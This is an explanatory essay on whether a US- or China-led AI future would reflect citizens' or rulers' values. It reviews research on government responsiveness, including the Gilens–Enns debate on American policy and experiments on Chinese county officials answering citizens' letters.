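# Whether Citizens' Values or Rulers' Values Would Shape an AI Future Led by the United States or China

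## What does it mean for citizens' values, or rulers' values, to shape an AI future?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments see the technology as a source of economic and military power. People who expect AI to become far more powerful often have a view about which country should develop it first. Many of them argue that because Americans prize liberty and privacy, or because Chinese people prize harmony and common prosperity, a future led by that country's AI would reflect those values. Political scientists have spent decades studying how far governments do what their citizens want, and their work bears directly on whether this argument holds.

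### An argument with a step missing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, urges democracies to form a coalition "centered on building AI according to their common values" and to deny advanced chips to their adversaries. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (Shen and Kessler 2024), published by the Washington think tank Third Way, discusses values in more detail, contrasting American ones such as privacy and free speech with Chinese ones such as collectivism and social harmony. Shen and Kessler infer these values mostly from government documents, namely President Biden's executive order on AI and the regulations of Xi Jinping's government. They also cite some polling, including a 2022 survey in which 91 percent of Chinese respondents trusted their government, compared with 37 percent of Americans.

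If a country leads in AI, its AI will not necessarily serve the values most of its people hold, because some person or small group commands an AI system, not the whole population. To conclude that the AI will serve those values, we must also assume that whoever commands it will act on them. That assumption may be true, and truer in one country than in the other, but polls of citizens cannot establish it. Government documents cannot either, since they record what officials chose to write. For example, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden signed it, though American values had probably not changed much in that time.

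Arguments for a Chinese lead have the same gap. One example is the suggestion, in the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, that the Chinese Communist Party would share the wealth from advanced AI more fairly.

### Who would command decisive AI?

The missing premise matters most for decisive AI, meaning AI that gives whoever controls it an advantage that no rival at home or abroad can counter. Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

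Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this claim more asserted than demonstrated. He asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. And if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. The dispute is unsettled, so decisive AI is an assumption here, not a forecast. If such a system existed and obeyed someone, whose values would it serve?

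The ruler here is the person or small group whose orders the AI would follow. This could be a head of government and a few officials, the leadership of a party, as in China, where the Communist Party stands above the state, or the executives of the company that built the system. Amodei cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century as cases in which companies captured the state or behaved like one, and he worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or to companies. The possibility of corporate rulers complicates the phrase "American-led", because Americans vote for a president but not for the chief executive of Anthropic or OpenAI. An argument from American democracy therefore has little bearing on a future in which one of those executives gives the orders.

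### How a popular wish could reach a ruler

Suppose that AI does most of the work people now do for pay, and that the income goes to whoever owns or commands the systems. The ruler must then decide how to share it. One option Amodei mentions is a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Another is universal capital accounts, which would give each person a stake in investments. A ruler could also pay only supporters, or pay everyone on condition of obedience. Suppose further that most citizens want a large, equal and unconditional payment. That wish could affect the ruler's decision in four ways.

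One is constraint, where the ruler shares the income out of fear of electoral defeat, revolt, or disobedience by officials and soldiers. Constraint works even on a selfish ruler. But it is only as strong as the ruler's need for other people, and the people whose support a ruler must keep (the "winning coalition") may be far fewer than those with a formal say in choosing the ruler (the "selectorate"). It also weakens if machines can replace those people. Amodei's example is a fully automated drone army, which could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to resist.

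Selection acts earlier, when citizens choose a candidate who already believes in sharing the income. She then shares it without anyone having to threaten her. Selection can fail between the election and the decision, because she may change in office or someone who never stood for election may end up in command of the AI.

Rulers may also hold the same values as other citizens, because they go to the same kinds of schools and grow up hearing the same stories about what people owe one another. A ruler with those values might share the income even when nobody could force them to. Because this route doesn't depend on an institution, it could matter a great deal under decisive AI. It is also the hardest route to be confident about, because people who reach the top of a government, a party or a company are unusual, and the values they hold in ordinary life may not guide how they use extraordinary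 power.

The last route is to write popular values into the AI itself, or into the law that binds it, before the ruler gives an order. Amodei proposes making autonomous weapons subject to court orders and legislation, perhaps with a court controlling an off switch. By analogy, an AI that managed public money could be designed to refuse to divert payments that a legislature had approved.

If values are built into AI by design, it matters who writes them. Shen and Kessler quote Chinese regulators' guidelines that AI software "should reflect the core values of socialism", and the party drew up the official list of those values. In the United States, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the "constitution" of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have. The newsletter Obsolete,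 in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, dismisses the exercise as little more than market research, since the company alone decides whether and how to use the answers, and nobody asked the participants whether to build such systems at all. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has suggested that representative governments might have input into the constitution, but Obsolete reports that he would not do this today because he considers legislatures too slow.

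The objection seems right but incomplete. Design passes on the designers' values. They include popular values only if one of the other routes has already given them a reason to, although those values might outlast the reason once they are written in.

### Agreement and influence

Policy can match public opinion without being shaped by it, so checking for a match can be a very misleading test of whose values shape an AI future. Congruence is agreement between policy and opinion, whatever the cause. Responsiveness is how much a change in what people want changes the chance that a government adopts a policy. Accountability is the ability of others to punish or remove a ruler.

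In the earlier example of income from AI, citizens want the ruler to pay out 40 percent of it in equal shares. The ruler listens only to a dozen business advisers, who also favour 40 percent because customers need money to buy things. The ruler pays 40 percent, so congruence is perfect even though public opinion has no influence. A year later, after more people have lost their jobs, citizens want 60 percent. The advisers still want 40, so the payment doesn't change. Responsiveness was zero all along, but nobody could have seen that while citizens and advisers agreed.

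Accountability is different from responsiveness. A ruler whom voters can dismiss at the next election is accountable, even if that ruler has ignored them so far. If nobody can remove a ruler who acts on opinion polls, that ruler is responsive but not accountable.

The example is more realistic than it looks. In *Measuring Political Inequality*, Bartels (2023) reviews studies from various countries and finds that citizens commonly differ greatly in their influence over policy but less in how often policy agrees with them. He notes that scholars sometimes call this "democracy by coincidence". The political scientist Martin Gilens accepts that politicians who followed only the affluent would still satisfy middle-income Americans whenever the two groups agreed. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* goes further and argues that policy ends up about where middle-income Americans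 would put it even on issues where the two groups disagree.

Whether a government responds to changes in what citizens want is separate from whether its policy matches what they want. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, imagines two places that both have a minimum wage of $11. In one, citizens who used to want $10 come to want $11, so the policy now matches their view even though the government has done nothing. In the other, citizens who wanted $8 come to want $9, and the government raises the wage to $12. It has responded fully to the $1 change, but the wage is still $3 higher than citizens want.

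Matsusaka then compared 4,192 real votes by American state legislators, on 33 laws that later went to a referendum, with the referendum results in each legislator's own district. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random voting. Each additional percentage point of public support for a law was associated with a 1.08-point higher chance that a legislator voted for it. But across groups of legislators, a stronger link between public support and votes did not reliably mean that legislators sided with the majority more often.

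His measure of responsiveness is a correlation, which can arise without citizens influencing anyone. A third factor may move both policy and opinion, or leaders may persuade the public to want what the leaders already planned to do. The causal version, which Bartels calls influence, is the one that matters for the AI question. If a government and its people agree today only by coincidence, there is little reason to expect them to keep agreeing once AI changes what each side stands to gain.

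Even finding out what people want is difficult. Bartels points out that Americans are much more negative about government spending on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor". The results of a poll about sharing AI income could presumably depend on the same choice of words.

### The two political systems

American voters elect a president every four years, and the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two. In November 2026 Democrats took both chambers from President Trump's Republicans. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) gives them at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats. From January they will have more power to scrutinise the administration, challenge its nominees and block parts of its legislative agenda, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026), though the president keeps command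 of the armed forces. Federal judges, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, serve for life and can strike down laws and executive orders. The fifty states also make their own laws. California and New York have passed transparency rules for AI developers, and 23 states let citizens force a referendum on a new law. The leading AI systems, however, belong to private companies. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of several of these companies signed an accord on internal controls. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions.

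China's constitution places the country under the leadership of the Communist Party, which has about 100 million members. Every five years, a party congress elects a Central Committee, which elects the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the top body. In practice, senior leaders settle the names beforehand. Seven men took seats on the Standing Committee in 2022, led by Xi Jinping, who also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. A hierarchy of people's congresses runs alongside the party. Citizens vote directly only for the lowest congresses, in townships and counties, and the party oversees the choice of candidates. Each level then elects the one above it, up to the National People's Congress, which is formally the highest organ of state power but in practice approves what the party leadership has prepared. The courts also work under party leadership. Private companies build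 much of China's AI, but the party can force them to obey. In 2020, the authorities stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from listing on the stock market after Jack Ma made remarks that, according to Shen and Kessler, Xi thought too dismissive of the regime.

### Ordinary policy and a choice made once

Almost everything researchers know about how citizens influence governments comes from studies of ordinary policy. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) studied 39 U.S. state policies in areas such as abortion, health care and education. They found that policy responded strongly to public opinion but matched the majority's view only half the time. The laws in Matsusaka's sample dealt with plastic bags, tribal casinos, the hunting of mourning doves and the nickname of a university mascot.

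Voters can revisit decisions like these and undo them, as they did when they repealed 15 of Matsusaka's 33 laws. Politicians know in advance that this can happen, and in the standard theory of elections, officials serve voters because they will have to face them again. A ruler who decided how to share the income from decisive AI might never have to face anyone again. The decision could come quickly, when citizens had barely formed a view on it, and later votes might not be able to reverse it.

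The direction of this bias is unclear. The question of who gets the income from AI would attract far more public attention than plastic bags, so a ruler who still needed votes might follow public opinion more closely than the averages suggest. But once a ruler no longer needed votes, he or she might not follow it at all, even if the same government had been responsive on schools and hospitals.

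## How closely does American policy follow what most citizens want?

The best-known answer is that American policy hardly follows what most citizens want, which the political scientist Martin Gilens argued in a 2005 article and in his 2012 book *Affluence and Influence*. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reexamined Gilens's data and concluded that they cannot show this. Gilens had repeated the claim with Benjamin Page in a 2014 article, after which news media asked whether the United States was an oligarchy, and more than 8,250 academic works have cited this research. If Gilens and Page are right, the argument from American values is in trouble even without considering AI, because the American government would already be ignoring most Americans.

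### How Gilens measured influence

Gilens collected 1,779 opinion poll questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether the government should make a specific change, such as raising the defence budget, abolishing the tax penalty on married couples or letting the president strike single items out of spending bills. For each proposal, he estimated support at the 10th percentile of income (people poorer than about 90 percent of Americans), the 50th and the 90th. Few respondents in any poll were exactly at those percentiles, so he fitted a curve relating income to support across all respondents and read the three values off it. He then checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

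Enns writes the relationship that Gilens was looking for as a simple equation:

Policy = a + b × Preferences + error

The slope, b, measures responsiveness, which is the difference in a proposal's chance of adoption associated with a given difference in its support. The intercept, a, captures how readily the government adopts proposals regardless of support, and the error term covers everything else.

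Across all the proposals, the slope was 0.31 for the lowest income group and 0.49 for the highest. Gilens used odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance that an affluent person favours a proposal rises from one in two to two in three, the odds double, and a slope of 0.49 means that the odds of adoption rise by about 40 percent. For the lowest income group, the same change in support goes with a rise of about 24 percent in the odds of adoption. On these figures, policy tracked the preferences of the affluent more closely, but it tracked those of poorer people too.

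Rich and poor Americans mostly support the same proposals. The correlation between support at the 10th and 90th income percentiles is 0.84, and between the 50th and 90th it is 0.94, where 1 would mean that support in the two groups rises and falls perfectly together. Even if officials listened only to the affluent, proposals more popular with everyone else would still be adopted more often, because the affluent tend to favor them too.

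Gilens addressed this problem by looking only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. That left 723 proposals for comparing the lowest and highest groups. Among these, the slope for low-income Americans fell to 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the slope for the affluent was 0.46. Middle-income Americans did no better than the poor when they disagreed with the affluent. Gilens concluded that even Americans at the 70th income percentile seemed powerless in such cases.

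In their 2014 article, Gilens and Page reached a similar result by a different method. They used all 1,779 proposals in one statistical model, which estimates the influence of average citizens, the affluent and organised interest groups, holding the other two constant in each case. Their estimate was 0.03 for average citizens and 0.76 for the affluent, whom they called economic elites. This is the basis for their claim that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

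### How a sensible rule can hide influence

Enns argues that restricting the data to disagreements, to find out who wins them, can hide a group's influence. Enns attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data vanishes or reverses in the combined data.

The 10-point rule sorts proposals into two groups, those the affluent support more than the poor do and those they support less. In the first group, low-income support can't exceed 90 percent, because affluent support would then have to exceed 100 percent. In the second, low-income support can't fall below 10 percent. So the first group leans towards proposals with little support among the poor, and the second towards proposals with a lot. The first group is also larger in Gilens's data and, for whatever reason, the government adopts proposals from it more often than equally popular ones from the second.

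The numbers in the following table are invented, and each row represents 100 proposals. In the "Adopted" column, officials respond equally to both income groups, but an extra 10 proposals per row are adopted when the affluent like them more. In the last column, the extra number is 20.

| Who likes the proposals more | Low-income support | Affluent support | Adopted | Adopted with a larger head start |
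|---|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 50 | 50 |
| Low-income people | 50% | 30% | 30 | 20 |
| Low-income people | 70% | 50% | 40 | 30 |

In the "Adopted" column, the government adopts 10 more proposals within each pile when low-income support rises by 20 points. In the pooled figures, it adopts 40 percent of proposals whether low-income support is 30, 50 or 70 percent. The 50 percent case averages two rows, one with 50 adoptions and one with 30. The poor therefore appear to have no influence. With the larger head start, the pooled figures fall from 40 to 35 to 30 percent as low-income support rises, as though officials were acting against the wishes of the poor, although within each pile they still adopt more of what the poor support.

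Gilens's real data have the same structure. Within each pile, proposals with more support from low-income Americans were more likely to become law. That relationship disappears only when the piles are combined.

To test whether this could account for the whole result, Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which both groups had equal influence, with a true slope of 0.164 for each. The datasets had the same averages and correlations as the real one, including the head start. When he applied the 10-point rule, the typical slope was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found.

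He also tried two corrections on the actual data. First, he discarded proposals until both sets had the same spread of support, while keeping the gaps above 10 points. This raised the low-income slope from 0.02 to 0.44 and lowered the affluent slope to 0.31, according to Enns's supplement. Second, he kept all 723 proposals and added a term for the head start, which gave slopes of 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

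When researchers apply the rule to other groups, they get conclusions that few people would accept. Those who used it on men and women found that policy ignored what women wanted or even moved against it, though women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men. When Enns used it on party supporters, Democrats and independents appeared to have had no influence for more than two decades, a period that includes Bill Clinton's presidency. Any one of these implausible results could be true, but getting several from the same method is a good reason to distrust it.

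Simpson's paradox doesn't refute the 2014 article, which kept all the proposals. The dispute over that article is about survey error. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that middle-income Americans might be as influential as the affluent without the model detecting it, as Elkjær and Klitgaard recount in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a review of 25 studies. Gilens replied that overlap between the groups' preferences makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, and that Bashir had kept only an unrepresentative selection of about 5 percent of his simulated datasets. With all the datasets included and another step in the simulation corrected, fewer than 1 percent of the simulations gave a result near zero.

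That seems a good answer to Bashir, but it doesn't settle the matter. Gilens accepts that errors in measuring different groups' opinions bias the estimates if the errors are correlated, and he corrected for this. Enns finds that the results change substantially with the size of the correction. Nobody can know the right size exactly, but he thinks Gilens's figure is almost certainly too high. Elkjær and Klitgaard attribute a further worry to James Stimson. Richer people tend to know more about politics, so polls may measure their preferences more accurately, and this kind of model tends to show more influence for the group whose preferences are measured best.

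### What the reanalysis leaves open

Enns doesn't claim that rich and poor have equal influence, and his simulations show that the repaired method couldn't support that claim. He created artificial data in which officials followed only the affluent, then balanced the two piles as before. The slopes were 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent, even though the poor had no influence. When officials instead followed only the poor, both slopes were 0.31. The two groups' preferences overlap so much, even on proposals with a wide gap between them, that the method shows responsiveness to both groups whichever one officials follow.

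The invented table has the same ambiguity. Its "Adopted" column comes from officials who care equally about both groups and give some proposals a head start. But officials who ignored the poor and adopted 15 proposals plus one for every two points of affluent support would produce the same four numbers.

The head start therefore matters a great deal, and nobody has explained it. By Enns's estimates, a proposal with 80 percent support among the affluent has roughly a 49 percent chance of adoption if low-income people like it less than the affluent do, and about 33 percent if they like it more. This gap is hard to explain if the government simply follows the views of people at the 90th income percentile, because the opinions of the poor would then make no difference at a given level of affluent support. Survey error might produce some of the gap. Otherwise, something else is favouring proposals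 that the affluent like more than low-income people do. Enns takes up political scientist Robert Erikson's suggestion that it could be the wider political environment, which might include business lobbies, the very rich and politicians' own views.

In a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much the political conclusion has changed if proposals do better when the affluent are more supportive of them. Gelman thinks people always understood "politicians listen to the rich" as a relative claim, and he doesn't think Enns's work refutes it.

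Enns answers that giving a better chance to proposals the affluent support more than low-income people do is different from responding to the affluent, and may not benefit them. His example is a 1986 proposal to cut $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Only 17 percent of the affluent supported it, but because even fewer low-income people did (6 percent), it counted among the proposals with a better chance of passing.

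The two positions are compatible. The head start also helps proposals that people at the 90th percentile dislike, so whatever causes it needn't be serving them. It still works against poorer Americans, who disliked the Medicare cut even more. Gilens's conclusion that poorer Americans' opinions have no influence on policy no longer has good support. There is good support for the weaker conclusion that American politics tilts against them, though the tilt may have little to do with whom officials listen to.

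### The public as a whole, and who wins disagreements

Since the data can't separate the income groups, Enns treats the public as one group and compares it with organised interests. Gilens had recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups on each proposal, and these are almost uncorrelated with public opinion, which makes the comparison much easier. With the other groups' positions held constant, the odds of adoption were about 22 times higher for the most popular proposal than for the least popular. Moving from the strongest business opposition to the strongest business support multiplied the odds by about 11. The same shift among mass-membership groups, such as unions and the National Rifle Association, multiplied them by about three. The difference between the estimated effects of the public and business is not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that both matter.

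The podcast Strength In Numbers presented Enns's paper as a sign that democracy "might be working better than you think". That is a fair reading for the public as a whole. But the paper isn't evidence that poorer Americans have influence of their own, because the public's opinions correlate at 0.95 with those of the affluent. It also doesn't prove that public opinion caused the policies.

Other researchers have avoided part of the statistical problem by asking which group gets its way when groups want opposite things. Elkjær and Klitgaard describe how Branham, Soroka and Wlezien did this with Gilens's data. Majorities of the affluent and the middle class took opposite sides on only about one proposal in ten. When they did, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Brunner, Ross and Washington used votes instead of polls, comparing how California legislators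 voted on 77 issues with how the poorest and richest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. Enns reports that they did not find that people with lower incomes had less representation.

However, Elkjær and Klitgaard gathered 1,163 estimates of how closely policy follows public preferences from published studies and found that policy reflected the preferences of higher-income people more overall, although results varied widely between studies. The gap between income groups was much bigger in models that included several groups at once than in those that looked at each group separately. Much of the disagreement about American democracy is therefore about which statistical model to trust, and models with several groups are the most exposed to the survey-error problem.

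Gilens's most important objection, which doesn't depend on any of these estimates, is that getting the policies you want by coincidence is no substitute for democracy. Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* had used the match between policy and middle-income opinion to explain why middle-income voters don't revolt against their supposed lack of influence. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that he and Page regard citizens who win in this way as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". He also pointed out that the affluent are twice as likely as the middle class to see the policies they strongly favour adopted.

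In his rejoinder, *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns noted that this last comparison rests on 5.1 percent of the data. If the middle class had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 policies would have turned out differently between 1981 and 2004.

Twenty policies in more than two decades should make little difference to how satisfied middle-income Americans are with their government, but the finding is much less reassuring when applied to decisive AI. The ruler of such a system might make only a handful of important choices, and rich and middle-income people may have no reason to agree about them. For instance, people who own shares in AI companies and people who have lost their wages would disagree about how to share the income from AI, and only real influence over that decision would help the second group.

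### The very rich

None of this work observes the very rich, whom most readers probably picture when they hear that the rich rule. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022. Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much together. Page and Gilens suspect that multimillionaires and billionaires have much of the influence they found, but the polls they used include too few such people to test this.

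Gilens's data can support that suspicion only if the opinions of the merely affluent match those of the very rich. Enns checked this assumption with a rare survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 policy questions, their answers correlated with the general public's at 0.67, which is a fair amount of agreement but far less than the 0.94 between the middle and the 90th percentile. If both figures hold, the correlation between the 90th percentile and the very rich can't exceed about 0.88, so the affluent in Gilens's data must resemble the middle class more than they resemble multimillionaires.

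So the very rich could have great influence that this research doesn't detect, and they certainly have access that others lack. Enns, citing work by Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, notes that some of their political networks require annual donations larger than the yearly income of a family at the 90th percentile. But neither access nor money guarantees that they get their way. Gelman mentions the recent election for mayor of New York, which Andrew Cuomo lost despite the support of very wealthy backers.

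Elkjær and Klitgaard reason that if money in politics were the main cause of unequal responsiveness, the rich would do best on economic policy, which affects their wealth directly, and on specific technical measures that few voters notice. Responsiveness would also be more unequal in the United States, where candidates depend on private donations, than in European democracies. They found no significant difference between policy areas, or between specific and general measures, and the gaps were smaller in the United States than elsewhere. They infer that the cause is more general. Politicians everywhere may respond to people who vote, or polls everywhere may measure poorer people's opinions less well.

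This counts against the simple claim that donors buy policy. But the reviewed studies compare broad income groups, so a billionaire who obtained one valuable exemption would hardly show up in them. To detect that kind of influence, researchers have to trace particular donations to particular decisions, as Enns recommends.

### Wishes that never become proposals

Every figure so far covers only proposals that pollsters asked about, and pollsters mostly ask about ideas that politicians, journalists or lobbies are already discussing. If a policy would be popular but nobody powerful proposes it, it never enters the data, and the failure to enact it doesn't count as a failure of responsiveness. Agenda setting is political scientists' term for the power to decide which policies get considered, and Enns lists it among the areas where influence may be most unequal.

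A commenter on Gelman's post suggested a version of this idea that would reconcile the competing results. In his account, the richest 1 percent disagree among themselves, and a proposal gets a hearing only if some faction of them supports it. Voters and interest groups then help decide which faction wins. If so, researchers would find that the public has real influence over everything on the agenda, even though the very rich control what gets onto it. The commenter admits he doesn't know how to test this conjecture, but Gilens's data couldn't rule it out. For example, if a majority wanted an equal share of the income from AI but no party or company ever proposed one, a study like Gilens's would not detect that preference.

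Officials may also fail to act on public opinion because they don't know what it is. In his exchange with Gelman, Enns argues that politicians can't be deliberately passing whatever the affluent favor more than the poor do, because they don't have such detailed information about each group's preferences. They have to judge from the people they meet, who are not a random sample. Another commenter, who had won a hotly contested local election, wrote that candidates spend much of their time asking people with money for contributions and end up discussing what matters to those people. One person's recollection proves little, but a politician in that position could serve donors while sincerely believing that she was serving the public. A ruler who controlled decisive AI and wanted to follow citizens' wishes could make the same mistake.

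It's also unclear how far results from domestic politics apply to foreign and security policy, where many decisions about powerful AI would probably fall. The proposals Gilens studied cover both areas, including tax changes, student aid, defence spending and a 1981 proposal to supply weapons to China, which 24 percent of affluent people and 12 percent of low-income people supported. An average slope across all the proposals doesn't show whether the government follows opinion equally closely in both areas.

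Security policy probably follows public opinion less closely than other policy does, because presidents can order many military and intelligence operations without a new law, and voters can't object to a secret programme. They can judge a long war because they see its deaths and expense. An AI project that the government classified, or that a company kept internal, would be more like the secret programme, at least until somebody revealed it or used the system.

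### Is this elite capture?

Elite capture means that a small, wealthy or well-connected group controls public decisions for its own ends. This is a stronger claim than unequal influence, though headlines about Gilens and Page's work tended to conflate the two. The evidence gives little support for capture by the upper middle class, who mostly want the same policies as everyone else and don't win often enough when they disagree. It also counts against the idea that business controls national policy in general, since public opinion predicts what the government does even after controlling for business groups' positions. It remains quite possible that a much smaller group has captured particular decisions or the policy agenda.

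Some of what looks like capture may be ordinary party politics. Elkjær and Klitgaard cite a finding by Lax, Phillips and Zelizer that senators vote with supporters of their own party. Republican senators side with the rich more often partly because Republican voters are richer on average. A senator who votes this way ignores the median citizen but still answers to several million people. In an AI future led by the United States, the values of people who support whichever party won the last election might therefore count for much more than those of Americans in general.

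There is also a theoretical argument against complete capture. Low- and middle-income people are a majority of voters, so they could remove politicians who ignored them. Bhatti and Erikson, whose reasoning Enns adopts, conclude that politicians could ignore this majority without losing office only if its members didn't notice or didn't care enough to act. The threat of removal should therefore protect the public best on visible issues that people feel strongly about, and least on obscure ones.

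American officials would respond to public opinion even if they were selfish and surrounded by donors, but only as long as voters can remove them from office.

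## How can Chinese citizens influence the party without competitive national elections?

Chinese citizens can't vote out the country's leaders, but they can protest, complain to higher officials or stop complying with a policy. A local official who lets discontent build up may miss a promotion.

Defenders of the Chinese system argue that China guards against dictatorship through a party that represents the masses as a whole, whereas Americans rely on individual votes. If a leader becomes oppressive and unpopular, they say, the masses will force the party to correct itself. This idea has a precedent in the mandate of heaven, the doctrine that an oppressive emperor loses his right to rule and his subjects may then justly revolt. If the defenders are right, popular values could shape a Chinese AI future without national elections. But they need to show both that the party acts on what people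 want and that it corrects or removes leaders who fail to do so.

### Writing to the county government

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested whether pressure from ordinary people changes what local officials do. They wrote to county governments through the forums that most counties run on their websites. In each letter, a man said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his elderly mother was ill and he could hardly afford his son's school fees. His residential committee had told him he wasn't eligible for dibao, a cash benefit for households with incomes below a level set by the local government, and he asked whether the county could help him get it.

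The researchers invented the man and randomly assigned each county one of four versions of his letter. The first contained only the request. In the second, he added that people around him had the same problem and that, if the county couldn't help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In the third, he said he would have to report the problem to higher officials, and in the fourth, he described himself as a long-standing party member who had always followed the party's leadership.

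| Letter | Replies, as a share of counties that received it | Replies, as a share of all counties assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 32% | 23% |
| Threat of collective action | 42% | 31% |
| Threat to complain to superiors | 40% | 30% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 36% | 26% |

The two columns show why accounts of this experiment give different baselines. The researchers assigned letters to all 2,869 counties but could deliver only 2,103, because they found no forum for 642 counties and couldn't post on another 124. The plain letter brought 166 replies, which is 32 percent of the 519 counties that received it and 23 percent of the 717 assigned to it. Pan and Xu's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* gives "approximately one third" in its text and the lower figure in its data table. Both are correct, but the higher figure is how often counties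 reply to letters they receive, while the lower one is closer to what a citizen in a randomly chosen county could expect.

Among counties that received a letter, the threat of collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points and the threat to complain raised it by 8, a difference too small to mean anything. The loyalty claim added 4 points, which could easily be chance. The threats also brought better answers. Of the 525 counties whose letter mentioned people doing something "together", 133 explained directly how to apply for the benefit, compared with 91 of the 519 that got the plain letter. Less helpful officials gave the man another office's telephone number or told him that his question wasn't specific enough.

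Chen and colleagues infer from the weak effect of claiming loyalty that the regime's winning coalition, its core supporters, may be a much smaller group than the party's membership. The inference isn't conclusive, because the loyalty claim did bring more replies in counties with active forums. Still, a party member who has to ask for welfare through a public website evidently has little influence.

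Even one vague sentence threatening protest or a complaint to superiors can matter to county officials. Staff regularly send summaries of online complaints to the county's chief executive and party secretary, and higher levels of government judge local officials partly on whether they prevent protests. Officials may also want to avoid the extra work that unrest causes, or to protect their opportunities for corruption. The experiment can't separate these motives, but public replies offer a clue about how officials see the two threats, since an official who fears a crowd has reason to let it see his answer, while one who fears his superiors would rather settle the matter quietly. The threat of collective action raised the share of counties that replied publicly by more than 10 percentage points. The threat to complain to superiors raised it by about 5, and whether that increase is statistically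 significant depends on the controls used.

Pan and Xu point out that Chinese counties' baseline response rate of one-third is higher than the roughly 20 percent at which American state legislators answer constituents on certain issues, and lower than the roughly 40 percent for members of Congress. Answering a letter is closer to customer service than to letting the writer decide anything, so the higher rate does not show that Chinese counties are more democratic than American statehouses.

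The imaginary man asked for a benefit that national policy already provided and didn't ask anyone to change the policy. Chen and colleagues chose a personal request for ethical and practical reasons, and they measured only whether and how officials wrote back. In the earlier AI income example, a citizen with this sort of influence might get her county to pay what Beijing's rules entitled her to, but she would have no say in whether the rules gave citizens 40 percent or 5 percent.

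One of the two successful threats, complaining to an official's superiors, also cannot be used against the top leadership. County officials worry about such complaints because their superiors can punish them, but the Politburo Standing Committee has no superiors. The other threat is collective action, which the party works hard to prevent.

### Delegates and petitions

China has nearly 2.8 million people's congress delegates, according to The Diplomat's *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People's Congresses?* (2025). The article cites research finding that delegates respond to their constituents and promote their interests within strictly policed bounds, though many observers dismiss delegates as rubber stamps.

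According to Chen and colleagues, a 2014 study by the political scientist Rory Truex compared citizens' policy preferences with the proposals that members of the National People's Congress put forward, and found evidence of representation in how well the two matched. The match does not prove that citizens influenced the proposals, since the party may already have signalled that it would welcome proposals on those subjects. The proposals also may not become policy. Truex's result is therefore good evidence that some public concerns are heard in Beijing, but weaker evidence that they change what the leadership decides.

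*The Case of Dwindling NPC Delegate Bills* (Changhao, 2025) describes two kinds of proposal that delegates can make. A "suggestion" needs one signature and usually goes to a government agency. A "bill" asks the legislature itself to act and needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least 30 delegates. In March 2025 the congress's nearly 3,000 delegates submitted 269 bills, the third year in a row with fewer than 300. More than 60 percent of them concerned laws that the congress's Standing Committee was already planning to work on. NPC Observer's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists proposals on subjects including taxes, data governance, the rights of older people and agricultural insurance. Such proposals can matter a great deal to the people affected without threatening anyone's hold on power.

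Changhao attributes the fall in bills to vetting. Since 2020 the Standing Committee has been developing a system in which government bodies brief delegates on their priorities before the delegates submit anything. The system also helps delegates meet "political standards" as well as standards of quality. Delegations now seem to filter out some proposals too. Suggestions have kept increasing, perhaps because the party finds it harder to monitor proposals that need no co-sponsors. This explanation is tentative because Changhao pieced it together from official work plans. If it's right, a study comparing delegates' bills with public opinion would have the same problem as Gilens's study of American policy, because it would leave out ideas that were blocked earlier.

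In the Table.Briefings interview *Changhao Wei* (2025), Wei says that the full congress has never rejected anything and that political loyalty increasingly determines who becomes a delegate.

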